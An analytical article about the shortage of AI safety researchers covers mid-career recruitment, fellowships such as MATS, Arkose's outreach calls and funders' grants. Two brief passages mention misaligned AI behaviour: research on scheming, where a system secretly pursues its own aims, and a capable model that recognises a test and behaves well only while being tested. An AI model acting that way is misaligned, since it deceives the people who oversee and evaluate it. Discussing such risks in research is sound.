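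A much smaller grant, the initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, is aimed more directly at newcomers. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. They will attend seminars, join working groups and meet people who build advanced models. Many professors can take a semester's leave, so they can try AI safety without giving up a permanent post. The 2025 call had offered mathematicians less help, since its most theoretical group included only two areas and it set a high bar for entirely new approaches.

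Tsimerman himself moved into the field recently. He co-wrote a 2025 paper on how AI could cause human extinction, and joined OpenAI's safety team after winning the Fields Medal in July 2026. In an interview for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he described using the publicity from the prize to direct as many people as he could into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after its first conversation with him. The institute's first full semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, so nobody yet knows how many visitors will keep working on safety after they return to their universities.

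In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also opened Project Tailwind, a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* lists plans to pay a bounty for successful referrals, use talent scouts, contact more people directly, and hold pitch days with other organisations. This is much more active recruitment than anything the funder has described for the 2025 call. Coefficient Giving is especially interested in staff at leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting their own projects. That might suit an experienced engineer, but a professor who wants to keep a laboratory and try one safety project in it would also have to become a founder.

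## Whether to recruit experienced people or train junior ones

AI safety organisations turn away most junior applicants, yet many cannot find enough senior researchers. That shortage is the main argument for funding mid-career moves. The best account of it comes from MATS, where John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work.

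### Too few supervisors

A junior researcher needs someone to suggest problems, check experiments and notice when a project is not making progress. A senior researcher can do this for only a few people before the quality of supervision falls, even if there is money to hire more. Teichman found that organisations therefore hire people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but could not get approval for new posts.

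AI tools are increasing the value of experience. Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents, because they can recognise a badly designed program and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accept the output, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to work on. Coding agents have improved considerably since those interviews, so the change could come sooner. But MATS did not formally check how accurate its similar 2024 report had been, so it is hard to know how much to trust employers' forecasts.

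The supply of junior researchers is growing fast. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one such fellowship, says it accepts about 3%. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, an August 2026 forum post, estimates that between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI. Some people probably do more than one fellowship, but a single year's fellows could still be about as numerous as the existing workforce.

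MATS has a stake in this subject because it trains researchers and received about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025, roughly 96% of the cash donations listed in its *Financial Transparency*. Some of Teichman's findings suit MATS, such as the importance of fellowships for hiring, but others are awkward for it, such as the difficulty employers have in absorbing the early-career people it mainly trains. Teichman describes the work as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on MATS for its account of researchers, so its agreement with Teichman is not independent confirmation.

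### Senior in safety, or senior in something else

AI safety is mainly short of people who are senior in the field itself, and hiring experienced people from other fields may not fix that. A cryptographer with 20 years' experience has supervised research and chosen good problems in cryptography, but not in AI safety.

Engineering skill carries over well to AI safety work. At the leading AI companies, the people who put safety research into production have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to MATS, this takes senior software engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry. However, the companies tend to fill these posts with their existing engineers, who already know the systems, so an engineer from a bank or a hospital would find it harder to get one.

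Management skills also transfer to AI safety research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find, and argues that a good one need not be a great researcher. Someone who has run a laboratory or an engineering team for ten years already knows how to keep several projects moving and when to stop one. Hiring such people as managers could let the field's senior researchers spend more time on the scientific side of supervision.

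Experienced scientists also bring experimental method and knowledge of a neighbouring field's literature, and there are signs that AI safety needs both. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream academic work. It also describes a paper warning that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. Researchers in both fields belonged to small communities and tended to over-interpret what they saw. Someone trained in another field may find it easier to ask for a control condition. Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, though the article criticises the close ties between funders and researchers.

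The ability to choose safety problems is less likely to carry over. According to 80,000 Hours, research leads don't need to program as much as contributors do, but they need better research taste and theoretical understanding. Research taste is the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and how large a project to attempt. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns that it takes a long time to build, and advises newcomers to use ideas from more senior researchers in the meantime. Some research taste is general, since any good scientist can recognise a project that is too big. But an expert in software testing could design an excellent test for harmful answers and overlook that a capable model might recognise the test and behave well only while being tested.

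How much this matters depends on how long an experienced newcomer needs help. Suppose, for illustration, that each supervisor can guide four people at a time. Over six years, an experienced outsider who needs one year of guidance can supervise four people for the other five, a net gain of 19 years of supervision (20 provided minus one used). A junior researcher who needs five years of guidance provides only four years of supervision in the same period, a net loss of one. If the outsider needs four years of guidance instead, the gain falls to four years, and an outsider who never learns to choose good safety problems may never supervise anyone. The case for recruiting from other fields therefore depends on newcomers becoming supervisors quickly, and nobody seems to have measured how long that usually takes.

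Outsiders also lack the references that employers trust most. Teichman found that the best evidence for a candidate is having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students. An employer that would be badly hurt by a hiring mistake may prefer a 25-year-old whose mentor it knows to a head of department whom nobody in the field has worked with.

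### The case for junior researchers

Fellowships give junior people those references. A mentor watches a fellow work for several months and can then tell an employer how quickly the person runs experiments, how well they write and how much help they need. Some employers run fellowships themselves, and more than 40% of the fellows in Anthropic's first cohort later joined the company full-time, according to the announcement *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. But some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

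MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says other fellowships probably do less well, because MATS is unusually prestigious. MATS also selects so strictly that some of its alumni would probably have found safety jobs anyway. Still, MATS has published outcome figures, which Coefficient Giving has not done for CDTF or the 2025 call.

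Employers also still want people who can carry out experiments, whom MATS calls "Iterators". They quickly test and develop ideas within an existing research programme, while "Connectors" create new programmes. Demand was strongest for Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, describes the same shift as just beginning. Bright graduates and experienced engineers can both become good Iterators fairly quickly, but the engineers usually give up a much larger salary to do it.

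Many of the field's senior people started as junior researchers in it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is a MATS alumnus. A funder that stopped training juniors to pay for mid-career moves might gain supervisors now but run short of them later, although that shortage matters less to anyone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within a few years. Funders don't always have to choose between the two groups, because fellowships accept some older applicants, and MATS's fellows vary in age and formal qualifications.

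Some people think entry should be difficult. In the comments on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, one reader argued that requiring sacrifices to enter the field selects for committed people. Someone who takes a large pay cut for a three-month fellowship with no job at the end probably cares about the problem. But the reader conceded that family obligations would stop some committed people too.

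Judging commitment by willingness to sacrifice has a serious weakness, because it works well only when candidates would find the sacrifice about equally hard. A recent graduate can spend three months in Berkeley without giving up much, while an equally committed parent may have to refuse. Employers who judge commitment by who turns up will partly select for savings and freedom from family duties. Transition grants from CDTF or BlueDot reduce the financial part of this bias, and applicants still have to show some commitment by planning the move and applying.

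### Arkose's calls to experienced researchers

Arkose, a small non-profit, sought out experienced people instead of waiting for them to apply. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 mid-career machine-learning professionals. It invited 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. Of the 311 calls, 179 came from emails to researchers with papers at the main machine-learning conferences. In a breakdown published shortly before it closed, Arkose judged that 46% of the people it had reached this way knew nothing about AI safety beforehand. Few of them would have been likely to apply for a fellowship.

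The supply of promising names may have been limited. In an earlier funding appeal, Arkose said its response rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after a change of director. It thought one reason was that it had already written to the people most likely to be interested. The new director was also in Britain, so American researchers had to take calls in the morning.

A typical call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of participants had only one. Staff explained why AI could cause a catastrophe, discussed safety research related to the person's own work, and suggested jobs, courses or sources of money. They could also introduce people to 41 expert advisers. They often discussed open research funds with professors, so a few may have heard about the 2025 funding call this way.

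About 52% of the 311 participants gave feedback immediately after their first call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of all participants. The true share could be higher, because some of the roughly 150 people who gave no feedback might have agreed.

But this is weak evidence that the calls changed anyone's career. People answered straight after the call, before they had time to do anything differently, so they were predicting their own behaviour. They had also just spent half an hour with someone friendly and helpful, which tends to make people answer generously. "Accelerated" could mean reading a paper a month sooner or leaving a job. In an earlier set of 115 responses, the most common estimate was one to three months. Arkose also had no comparison group, and some participants came through MATS or 80,000 Hours and may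 already have been on their way into the field.

Evidence of what people did later is more informative, but there is very little of it. In its earlier appeal, Arkose reported 12 replies to a questionnaire sent six months after the call. Five people had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, so these proportions can't be applied to everyone who had a call.

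Arkose's approach could still have been good value. Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000, so if one call in 50 had led a professor to start working on safety, the cost per professor would have been about $50,000. That is less than BlueDot's average transition grant, though the professor might then also need a research grant.

Arkose closed because it ran out of money. It had sought $200,000, about 1% of MATS's cash donations in 2025, to continue for another year. Arkose says several funders told it that it was close to meeting their standard, but it received little feedback and has not named the funders that turned it down. Because their reasons are unknown, the closure is poor evidence about whether contacting experienced researchers works.

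### From interest to a job

Experienced people who are already persuaded also have trouble, according to 2026 interviews with 18 of them. One went through an eight-month hiring process with eight hours of work tests, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial, which was more than the candidate would have expected for a higher-level job in another industry. Nine candidates did not know which parts of their experience employers cared about. Three organisations admitted that they found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field, and five interviewees described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional ability.

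Employers had some reason to be careful. One found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. The sample is limited evidence about researchers because it was small and included many candidates from policy, law and operations. The interviewers also did not separate people who had already made the move from those still trying.

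One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. The field-wide model in MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* can be used to estimate what one more applicant would add, assuming the employer always picks the best candidate. If candidates' potential impact follows an exponential distribution, in which the best people are not vastly better than the rest, the 671st applicant raises the expected impact of the hire by only 1/671 of an average candidate's impact. If a few candidates are far better than everyone else, as in a heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution with shape parameter 2, the same applicant adds about 1/52, or 13 times as much. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth. Under either one, encouraging large numbers of experienced people to apply does much less good than finding a few who are exceptional, or who can do a job that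 has hardly any applicants.

That favours the approach in *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* of choosing people by their record and inviting them directly. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to identify leading debaters of the past decade. The debaters did some reading and attended two days of talks and discussions, and the organisers are now helping those interested apply for positions. The post suggests trying the same with mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals. Participants who decided to change career would then receive a transition grant from BlueDot or Coefficient Giving, and finally be matched with a co-founder or advisers who know the field.

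The post argues that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach experienced people enough about AI safety. One objection in the comments is that this may not be enough, except perhaps for operations staff, who could learn the rest on the job. Another is that barriers shouldn't be removed before people understand what they are for, since organisers can't easily tell in advance who shares the field's concerns. A further objection is that recruiting this quickly could damage the community in the long run, which might be worth it if AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, but should be a deliberate choice.

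The doubts about training are convincing when applied to research leads. The post advises organisers to skip the field's internal disagreements because the aim is to leave people wanting to join. But many of those disagreements are about which problems matter, which is what an experienced scientist most needs to learn. A weekend might be enough to recruit a communications director, and the post names communications, operations and management as the work that mid-career people fit best. For researchers, the semester that Tsimerman's institute plans to offer mathematicians seems more realistic.

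Coefficient Giving sees a gap in support for experienced people, though mainly in fields other than AI safety. Its 2026 call for proposals led to 28 career grants, which it aimed partly at this group because so much existing support is for students. It had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at 25%, and received 474, according to its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). The grants came to about $13 million, compared with the $5 million it had expected to spend. Thirteen of them support career changes across all its priority areas, and the others are most concentrated in global health and development. None of the 22 recipients it describes specialises in AI safety, although its other funds expect to support up to 16 more applicants.
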